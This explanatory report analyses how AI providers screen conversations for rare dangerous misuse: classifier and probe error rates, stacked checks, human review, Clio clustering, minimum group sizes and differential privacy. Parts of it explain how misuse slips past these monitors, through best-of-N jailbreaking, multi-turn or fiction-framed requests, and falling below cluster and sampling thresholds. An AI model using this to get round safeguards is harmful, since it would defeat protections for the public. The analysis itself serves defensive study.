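# User privacy and the detection of rare, dangerous misuse of AI systems

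## What providers can see, and why rare misuse is hard to find

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on servers that their providers own or rent, not on the user's device. The provider therefore holds the full text of each exchange at least until the model finishes generating its answer. People use these assistants for homework and code, but also to discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the providers promise them privacy. A very small number of people bring plans to hurt others. *Rare dangerous misuse* means the use of an AI system to work toward severe harm, by so few people that it makes up a tiny share of all traffic.

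A provider that wants to catch those few has to look for them among everyone else. Somebody must read innocent conversations in the process, and the number, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic, is higher than most people expect.

### From a prompt to a human reader

Automated checks run on both the user's message, called the prompt, and the model's response. Most of these checks are *classifiers*, programs that score how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as help with a nerve agent. A score above a chosen threshold produces a *flag*, which automatically marks the conversation or account as possible misuse.

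OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes one such arrangement. A fast classifier scans every conversation and checks only whether the content is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing each word, and pauses the answer midway until a separate check confirms that it is harmful or clears it.

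No person takes part in these steps, but one can review the content later because it is logged. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and classifier outputs from its API, the interface businesses use to build the model into their own products, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Flags then add up by account, and an account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". In this *human review*, a person reads the flagged content, or a summary of it, to decide what to do.

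Enforcement ranges from closer monitoring and stricter blocking to a ban. An API account often belongs to a business with many users of its own, so OpenAI lets these businesses send an identifier for each user. Without one, a measure meant for one person can affect the whole application. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying that a small trained team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. The team can ban the account and, if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, may refer the case to the police. Whether to make such a referral was the decision at issue after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

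Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic wrote this document for business customers in June 2026, when it made 30-day storage compulsory on its most capable models. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from that requirement by September.

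The terms for consumers are looser. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to open ChatGPT content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs that access too. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve its services, and that Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops reviewers from reading a user's chats to improve services, but not from reading them for safety.

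Human reviewers may read a consumer's chat to improve the product or for safety. Users can usually refuse the first kind of review, for which reviewers want typical conversations. Safety reviewers look for unusual ones, and letting users refuse that review would defeat its purpose.

### Three tasks that need different data

Even the labels "safety" and "improvement" are too broad, because providers search conversations for at least three things, and data that is enough for one is useless for another.

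A company can learn how people use its product from totals alone. If it wants to know whether customers write more code or more cover letters, it doesn't need their names or most of their conversations, since a sample gives nearly the same answer. Adding or removing one conversation barely changes the result, so the company can protect users' privacy and lose little accuracy.

Finding coordinated abuse requires linking activity across accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, describes a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but the repetition was evidence of abuse. Some attacks on the model itself are also visible mainly through repetition. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds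 of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An analyst who reviews requests one at a time is unlikely to notice such an attack. These patterns become easier to detect as the number of related requests grows.

Finding one person who plans severe harm is the hard case, because there may be no cluster to notice. The evidence is in that person's own conversations and may be scattered. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. The provider therefore needs the text, perhaps over weeks, and a way to trace it to an account so that someone can act on the discovery. It needs this for every user, since it doesn't know in advance whom it is looking for. A random sample of one conversation in a hundred would answer the product question well, but it would miss, on average, 99 of every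 100 dangerous conversations.

### Why almost every flag is wrong

A check's *detection rate* is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

A reviewer, or an innocent person whose conversation lands on the reviewer's screen, cares about something else: of the conversations with a flag, how many are dangerous? Take *N* conversations with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*. There are *bN* dangerous conversations, and the check flags *dbN* of them. There are (1 − *b*)*N* harmless ones, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and *N* cancels:

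$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When dangerous cases are very rare, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous is roughly *db/f*, where *d* is the detection rate, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is far above the base rate, most flagged cases will be false alarms, even with a high detection rate.

In an illustration with invented numbers, 100 of 1 billion conversations are dangerous, a base rate of one in ten million. A check that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 1 million harmless ones, so about one flag in 10,500 would be correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or more than forty working years for one person.

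People who hear "95% detection, 0.1% false alarms" tend to guess that a flag is probably right, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that monitor language models, considers a much less extreme case, in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious. Even then, only 44% of the flags are correct for a check with 90% detection and 10% false alarms. The 8% is an estimate for malicious queries of every kind, and the danger in the illustration is 800,000 times rarer.

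The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would find five more cases, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would avoid flagging 900,000 harmless conversations. For half of the flags to be correct, a single check could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10.5 million.

False flags also accumulate for individual users. Someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once that year if the errors occur at random. A provider that holds a single flag against a user will end up doing so for most of its heavy users.

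### Two checks in a row

The usual remedy is a second check that examines only the conversations the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates, it keeps about 90 of the 95 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 of the million harmless ones. A reviewer then reads roughly 11 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, and reviewing them all takes about 90 hours. The second check misses five more dangerous conversations, which brings the total missed to ten.

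Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is dangerous by *d/f*, here 950. The odds start at 1 to 10 million, rise to 1 to 10,500 after the first check, and reach 1 to 11 after the second. A third check of the same quality would bring them to 86 to 1. Out of a billion conversations, three imperfect programs in a row would flag 86 of the 100 dangerous ones and only one harmless one, which is suspiciously accurate.

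The multiplication assumes that the two checks err independently, so that a harmless conversation the first check wrongly flags is no likelier than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. But a novelist's poisoning scene sets off the first check because it is full of poison, and it can set off the second for the same reason. The combined false alarm rate therefore depends on the second check's false alarm rate among conversations that the first check already got wrong, which can be far above its rate on ordinary traffic. The table repeats the illustration under different assumptions about the second check.

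| Second check | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Harmless per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,000,000 | 10,500 |
| Errs independently of the first | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Repeats 10% of the first check's false alarms | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Makes exactly the same errors as the first | 95 | 1,000,000 | 10,500 |

Shared errors have one mild benefit. In the bottom row, the second check agrees with the first on every case, so it loses no further dangerous cases, but it also removes no false alarms.

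*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining checks: *confirmation*, which requires a flag from both, and *screening*, which sends requests the first check didn't flag to a second check and accepts a flag from either. In one measured example, screening raised detection from 88.0% to 92.3% and false alarms from 2.6% to 4.3%. Confirmation has the opposite effect, flagging fewer innocent people but missing more cases. A provider that advertises "two layers of checks" could be using either method.

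### Published error rates

The illustrative rates are plausible for a narrow subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set one classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to extract dangerous information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

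False alarm rates, though, depend heavily on whose conversations a provider checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A *probe* is a small classifier that works on the main model's internal activations. The table gives results for two Gemini models prompted to act as judges, and for the probe the researchers selected for further study.

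| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False alarms, harmless long exchanges about security | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Misses, direct requests for attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks that emerge over several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
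| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |

A security student is therefore ten to fifty times more likely than an ordinary programmer to set off these checks. The pattern also appears outside hacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of Anthropic's system, reports false alarm rates of 1.5% on a set of easier chemistry questions and 26% on a graduate-level set, though larger classifiers generally did better. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers in 2024 often flagged résumés, networking questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

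These are the conversations that go from a first check to a second. If the million false alarms in the illustration all resembled the harmless security questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the second check, about 141,000 innocent conversations would remain. That is more than 1,500 for each real case, compared with 11 in the calculation that assumed the checks were independent. This estimate is pessimistic, since some false alarms are simple accidents that any second check would clear, but the figure for a real system is probably well above 11.

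The evidence that real pairs of checks make independent errors is encouraging but thin. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that combining a probe with a language model improved results even where the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that they make different kinds of errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. However, they measured this on attacks, so it bears on what two checks both miss, not on how often both flag the same innocent chemist. They also note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

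The best published figure for live traffic comes from the same paper. Through December 2025, Anthropic ran a two-stage system on real conversations with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anything. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the system the company had described a year earlier. The flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so when misuse is very rare it serves as a ceiling on the false alarm rate. At 0.05%, the system would still flag 500,000 of every billion exchanges. Its detection rate on live traffic is unknown because nobody knows what it missed. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system, and they found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but rather indirect evidence that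 it would detect someone who asks careful questions and never tries to break it.

Other systems flag far more. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the two models, reports that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions set off its classifiers and acknowledges that some of the flagged requests are harmless. Anthropic later reported fewer mistaken flags for the successor, Fable 5.1, though its classifiers still triggered more often than those for Opus 5. Five percent of a billion sessions is 50 million, far too many for people to read. That rate is tolerable because a flag only means that a less capable model answers instead. A threshold suited to blocking or downgrading answers is much too low for deciding whose conversations a stranger reads, so a published flag rate means little unless one knows what happens after a flag.

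A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms within one system. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The previous model refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Detection improved by a quarter, while false alarms rose from 1% to 4.7%. That change may be worthwhile for preventing dangerous help, but it would make the system worse at choosing conversations for human review, because the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, *d/f*, fell from about 66 to about 18.

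Cost limits how much of this a provider can run on every conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks the cost of a language-model monitor into the tokens (fragments of words) it reads and those it writes. In a conversation of 40 messages, a monitor that looks at each message once reads at most 40 messages. One that rereads the whole history at every new message reads the equivalent of 820, about twenty times as much, and letting it reason in writing multiplies its output by ten to a hundred. But of the two, only the monitor that rereads the history has a chance of noticing intent that emerges slowly.

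A first stage that needs little computation is therefore appealing. A probe adds almost none because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues cut computation about fortyfold compared with running one large classifier on every exchange. Kramár and colleagues' system outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost by calling on Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. If no person reads what the first stage passes on, its errors waste computing time but don't compromise anyone's privacy.

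### What a privacy protection can block

The second check in the illustration is a privacy protection. It keeps 999,000 innocent conversations from a human reader, but also screens out five dangerous ones. A rule that showed reviewers only patterns common to many accounts would keep all million innocent conversations from being read, but would also hide every lone planner. If the only change were to permanently remove the account from each conversation, reviewers would still read 1,000 innocent conversations, without knowing whose they were, and could do nothing about the 90 dangerous people they had found. All three measures are called privacy protections. Such a measure can block the reading of innocent conversations, the finding of dangerous ones, or both, and one can tell which only by counting each separately.

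## Minimum group sizes and the patterns they hide

A *minimum group size* is the number of different accounts or conversations that must share a pattern before analysts can see it. An earlier form of the idea is *k-anonymity*, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002 as a condition on published tables. Each row must match at least *k* − 1 others on the attributes that an outsider could use to recognize someone, such as birth year, sex and postcode. With *k* set to 10, a hospital can publish a table of patients only if each patient matches at least nine others on these attributes. If one patient is the only man born in 1931 in his postcode, the hospital has to make the data less precise (for example, by giving the decade of birth instead of the year) or delete his row.

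The rule can still reveal private information. If all ten patients who look alike have the same illness, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the neighbour's diagnosis. A more important problem here is that the rule deletes unusual rows, such as those of a person planning a mass poisoning.

Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, concluded that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity are hard to apply to free-text descriptions, which aren't organized in rows and columns. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) cite a system called Urania that does offer a formal guarantee. Clio instead uses minimum counts of accounts and conversations, along with instructions to language models and some testing. When Tamkin and colleagues announced the tool in December 2024, they explained that it uses these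 minimums because a topic that seldom comes up might be specific to one person. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, but most of the published work calls it Clio.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts from a sample of conversations and records several attributes of each, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. An ordinary program computes some of them, such as the number of messages. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version, writes others, such as a summary, at most two sentences long, of what the user wanted. The model is instructed to leave out names and other proper nouns but to be specific about anything harmful, and one sample answer in its instructions describes a user who asked how to make anthrax. At this stage each conversation still has its own summary, so a single dangerous one is still visible.

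A second model then turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a preset number of clusters. It places one centre point for each cluster, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. (The *k* is the number of clusters and is unrelated to the *k* in k-anonymity.) K-means has no category for leftovers, so even a summary unlike any other is assigned to the nearest centre.

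A larger model names the clusters. For each one, it reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. There can be thousands of clusters, so the model groups them under broader titles and repeats the process until a few dozen remain at the top. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. Tamkin and colleagues trace one example from a public dataset, a request for a caption to a video about small-business marketing. It is grouped under social media captions, then social media content in general, and finally digital marketing.

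Four privacy protections sit along this path:

1. The model that summarizes conversations must leave out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes clusters must again leave out private details.
4. Another model, the auditor, rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3.

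Of Clio's privacy protections, only the minimum group size depends on the number of people. The others rely on a language model whose instructions concern identifying information, not how dangerous the content is. The auditor's instructions give the top privacy score to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts because it doesn't identify the user. An anonymous line about nerve agents would presumably pass too. The minimum size is therefore the main thing hiding someone who plans an attack alone, although the auditor can also hide some threats. A description that could identify a particular school scores 2, so Clio would remove a cluster of threats that named a school.

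### What Anthropic discloses about the minimums

Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimum sizes. They also withhold the number of clusters, because abusers could use it to work out how much they could coordinate without their activity showing up as a separate cluster.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the work tasks people bring to Claude, counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Those minimums are for that study, and other runs may use different ones. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic announces that future studies will use substantially higher minimums, but gives no figures. It decided to raise them after outside auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording.

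A reader can sometimes recover a count that the rule suppresses. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person or group. Someone looking for rare misuse could learn from such a count that a case exists, but not whose it is.

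The 2024 paper gives more detail about data policies. Its published results cover free and paid consumer accounts but not business customers. Clio processes raw conversations in a restricted environment, and only the clusters leave that environment. Clio does not support analysis by geography. Even safety runs exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero-data-retention agreements, so no version of the tool will find misuse in those accounts.

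### Tests on common topics

To check whether the clusters reflect what people talk about, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. When they ran Clio on these chats, 94% ended up under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about drug manufacture, dangerous do-it-yourself medicine and similar subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also lowered the quality of the artificial chats, and to some overlap between the categories.

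The 19,476 chats covered twenty subjects, an average of nearly 1,000 chats each. The test is good evidence that Clio measures common subjects accurately, but it provides no evidence about whether Clio would detect a subject that appears in only one chat.

The researchers also checked parts of the process by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out parts of a long conversation on several subjects, though they tended to keep the more harmful subjects. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

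The automated auditor checked for private information at three stages, using 5,000 real conversations (a table in the appendix gives the sample as 25,000). It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. That is a good result, but it may come from a small number of clusters. If each cluster held 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there would be only 50 clusters, and a tool that leaked private information in 6% of clusters would still get a clean result about one time in twenty. Annamalai and colleagues dispute that layered protections of this kind, or the outside audit Anthropic arranged in 2026, are enough.

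In another test, Claude gave each of 500,000 sampled conversations a *concern score* from 1 (harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. So the two methods broadly agree about which subjects are worrying. They may agree much less about individual conversations, since averaging over a cluster cancels many of the disagreements inside it. The concern score also comes from a model, but the researchers treated it as the truth for this comparison. They had some reason to, because it closely followed human ratings on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

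### How one dangerous user drops out

Suppose one person has 20 conversations about planning an attack. The figures below are illustrative, because Anthropic publishes neither the share of traffic it samples nor most of its minimum group sizes.

If Clio draws 1% of conversations at random, each of the 20 has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

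In more than four runs out of five, the data contain nothing this person wrote. A provider could remove this obstacle by sampling every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about half a million dollars. A large company could afford that, but the other obstacles would remain.

Next comes the minimum size. Suppose it is ten accounts. One account never passes, however many conversations it has and however large the sample. A group can pass, but sampling makes the requirement far stricter than it looks. If 1,000 accounts each have one conversation on the same subject, the number *X* that a 1% sample picks up averages 10, and the chance of reaching the minimum is

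$$P(X \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{9} \binom{1000}{i}\, 0.01^{\,i}\, 0.99^{\,1000-i} \approx 0.54$$

The table repeats the calculation for groups of other sizes.

| Accounts with one relevant conversation each | Average number in a 1% sample | Chance that at least ten appear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 500 | 5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Over 99% |

A minimum of ten accounts in a 1% sample therefore works roughly like a minimum of a thousand accounts in the full traffic. The rule that Handa and colleagues used would also hide a small conspiracy. If five people had 20 conversations each, the sample would contain about one of those 100 conversations, and the rule requires at least 15.

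Clio can still measure some uncommon patterns. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used it on 1.5 million consumer conversations to study how an assistant can weaken its users' grip on reality or on their own values. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A rate of one in a thousand would give 1,500 conversations, plenty for a cluster. The earlier illustration assumed that one conversation in ten million was dangerous, and at that rate a sample of this size would contain an average of 0.15 dangerous conversations. Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single transcripts, so it could not have followed a plan across conversations.

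A conversation that belongs to no large group sometimes stays in the results. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, and k-means puts many unusual conversations into large clusters. A dangerous conversation is then one of hundreds in a cluster whose title describes the others.

Averaging hides it there. Take a cluster of 500 conversations, of which 499 have a concern score of 1 and one has a 5. The mean is

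$$\frac{499 \times 1 + 1 \times 5}{500} = 1.008$$

An analyst who sorts clusters by mean score would find this one near the bottom. Tamkin and colleagues omit clusters with a mean below 1.75 from their comparison of concern scores with classifier flags, to keep the chart readable. For this cluster to appear there, 94 of its 500 conversations would have to score 5.

The title is unlikely to give the conversation away either. The model that writes it receives 50 of the 500 summaries, so the odd one has a 10% chance of being included, and the model is told to write a title that reflects most of the summaries. It is also told to describe harm plainly, and Anthropic warned its research partners that titles tend to emphasize the most worrying members of a cluster. This could make the odd conversation easier to spot, but only if the model receives its summary. With a 1% sample and clusters of 500,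 each of the attacker's 20 conversations has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the model that writes the titles, so the chance that any of them does is about 2%, even with no minimum size.

Clio had already given the conversation a score of 5, but averaging the scores loses that information. A list of every conversation that scored 5 would include it, but that list is just the output of another classifier, and a reviewer would again have to read through false alarms.

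### The version for safety staff

Anthropic addresses this problem by running Clio under different rules when the purpose is safety. These runs drop the minimum cluster size and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read the conversations in it. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. Safety runs also cover some traffic from Anthropic's API, which the published research leaves out.

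Tamkin and colleagues list rare behaviour among Clio's fundamental limitations. They write that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and so is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". They make no exception for safety runs, which have no minimum group size. Without the minimum, a lone planner's conversation can appear, but a random sample will probably still miss it. If the sample does include it, the cluster's title and mean score will still describe the other conversations in it.

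Staff can improve the odds by choosing what goes into a run. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude first answered a yes-or-no question about whether each conversation related to American politics, and Clio then grouped only those that did. Suspicious clusters often led to further runs, some manual review and, where warranted, the removal of accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit. A provider could screen for chemical weapons in the same way, but most of the detection would then happen in the screen, and its false alarms would be included in the clusters. In the earlier illustration, a first check flagged 95 dangerous conversations and a million harmless ones. If Clio sorted these into clusters of 500 without grouping the dangerous ones together, about one cluster in 20 would contain a dangerous conversation, along with some 499 harmless ones.

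The abuse that Clio uncovered involved high volume. Besides the network that produced search-engine keywords, Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. They also found several accounts with heavy traffic that were reselling access to Claude. The resellers are the clearest case for dropping the minimum size, because a rule that counts accounts could have hidden heavy activity by a few accounts. The two larger networks would probably have met the minimum, but staff could not have removed them without a way to trace clusters back to accounts.

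Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, and this may be its most useful contribution to finding lone offenders. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged too many harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures. Clio revealed these errors because each affected many people's conversations. Once Anthropic fixes an error, the improved classifier also applies to a person whose behavior no other user shares, and reducing false positives spares innocent users a review.

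Later accounts of the safety work do include individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a novice who used Claude to develop malware and tools for exposing people's identities, progressing from simple scripts to a suite that included facial recognition. Anthropic banned the account. It credits its classifiers, Clio and a second summarizing method together for all the cases in the report, without specifying which found whom, so the case can't show that clustering finds lone offenders. A classifier may have flagged the novice first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and publicly available information as sources.

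### Whether two versions answer the privacy objection

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that research with Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyzes a specific individual. It also says that a different version of Clio, used to improve safety systems, produces results that staff can link to accounts.

The separation addresses users' worry that a researcher or a curious employee will learn about their bankruptcy. In a 2026 pilot, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They received only descriptions and tallies, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before handing it over. The outside auditors, from Imperial College London, had two weeks with the published clusters and could not identify any user.

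Other users object to the company itself being able to search what they wrote and trace it to them. Separating the two versions doesn't help these users, because both can draw on the same consumer conversations, and the version that leads to accounts has no minimum group size. Their protection in that version is a restriction on which employees may look, so the objection is now about whether Anthropic enforces its access rules rather than whether the published patterns are anonymous. The 2026 audit can't settle that, because its threat model expressly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool. The 2024 paper doesn't report how many accounts staff opened after a safety run.

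Findings from the research version can also guide use of the enforcement version. When a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. These data contain no account names, so taking part in a study doesn't expose anyone directly. But the team can learn from a cluster title what to look for, and its colleagues in enforcement have a version of the tool that leads to accounts. Anthropic doesn't describe what happens after the handover, but a safety team that learned of a prohibited activity would probably search for the people involved.

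There is still a decent case for the arrangement. Anthropic holds the conversations whether or not Clio exists, and a reviewer who starts from cluster titles can rule out whole subjects without opening anyone's chats. After consulting civil-liberties experts, the company also voluntarily described the safety version in the paper that introduced the tool.

That case is stronger for spam networks and resellers than for one person planning severe harm. Staff who could trace clusters to accounts found abuse by spam networks and resellers that they would have missed by reading conversations one at a time. When the target is one person, users lose the protection of the group for little benefit, because the minimum size was only one of the things hiding that person.

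## Differential privacy and the limit it sets on finding one person

A minimum group size hides rare patterns, but how well it protects any one person is hard to measure. If a tool shows a topic only when ten accounts share it, someone who controls nine accounts can write about a topic and learn from the result whether a tenth person did too. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, prevents this by making the result partly random. Whatever a tool publishes must be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. An exact number defines "almost", and one can use it to calculate the best possible chance of catching a lone planner.

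### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a *mechanism*, a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a partly random result. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. A mechanism *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

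Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect. An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of about 11%, an ε of 1 a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 10 a factor of 22,000.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A mechanism that published each conversation in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Out of a billion conversations, it would publish about a thousand.

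It follows from the definition that privacy losses add up. Two results from the same data with ε of 1 and 2 have a combined ε of at most 3, so researchers set a limit on the total, called a *privacy budget*. It also follows that no later analysis of a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio and treats each conversation as a record. For a person with 20 conversations, the guarantee for the whole account therefore has an ε 20 times as large. If ε is 1 for each conversation, it is 20 for the account, and *e*^20 is about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of a user's whole history as an open problem. The calculations below treat an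 account as one record, which is probably how most users would understand the guarantee.

### The ceiling on detection

Let *D* contain the account of one person who is planning an attack, and let *D′* be the same data without that account. An analyst sees only the mechanism's result and has some rule for when to raise a flag. Let *E* be the set of results that lead to a flag. The probability of a flag when the planner is in the data is the detection rate *d*, and the probability of a flag when the planner is absent is the false alarm rate *f*. Putting these into the definition gives

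$$d \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false alarm rate of one per million, the detection rate is at most 2.7 per million. Flagging at random with the same false alarm rate would detect one per million.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate at one false alarm per million (δ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 per million |
| 1 | 2.7 per million |
| 5 | 148 per million |
| 10 | 2.2% |
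| 14 | Practically no limit |

The ceiling holds for every rule the analyst could use. A more skilled analyst or a better AI model can't exceed it, because both only process what the mechanism has already released.

So far, the comparison has been between data with a planner's account and the same data without it. Comparing a planner with a harmless user instead means removing one account and adding another, which doubles ε. At ε = 1, the result can therefore multiply the odds that a particular account is dangerous by at most *e*², or about 7.4. The classifier in the earlier illustration multiplied the odds by 950. If one account in ten million is dangerous, the private result could raise the odds for a given account to at most about one in 1.4 million.

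### Groups of accounts

The ceiling rises quickly when several people do the same thing. To get from a dataset with no planners to one with *k* planners, add them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each step contributes another factor of *e*^ε, so with δ = 0 the ceiling becomes

$$d \le e^{k\varepsilon} f$$

Solving for *k* gives the smallest group that an analyst could find at a chosen detection rate:

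$$k \ge \frac{\ln(d/f)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 90% detection with one false alarm per million, *d/f* is 900,000 and its natural logarithm is 13.7. The group therefore needs at least 14 accounts at ε = 1 and at least 138 at ε = 0.1. If δ is one in a million instead of zero, the δ allowances also add up along the chain, but the minimum at ε = 1 is still 14.

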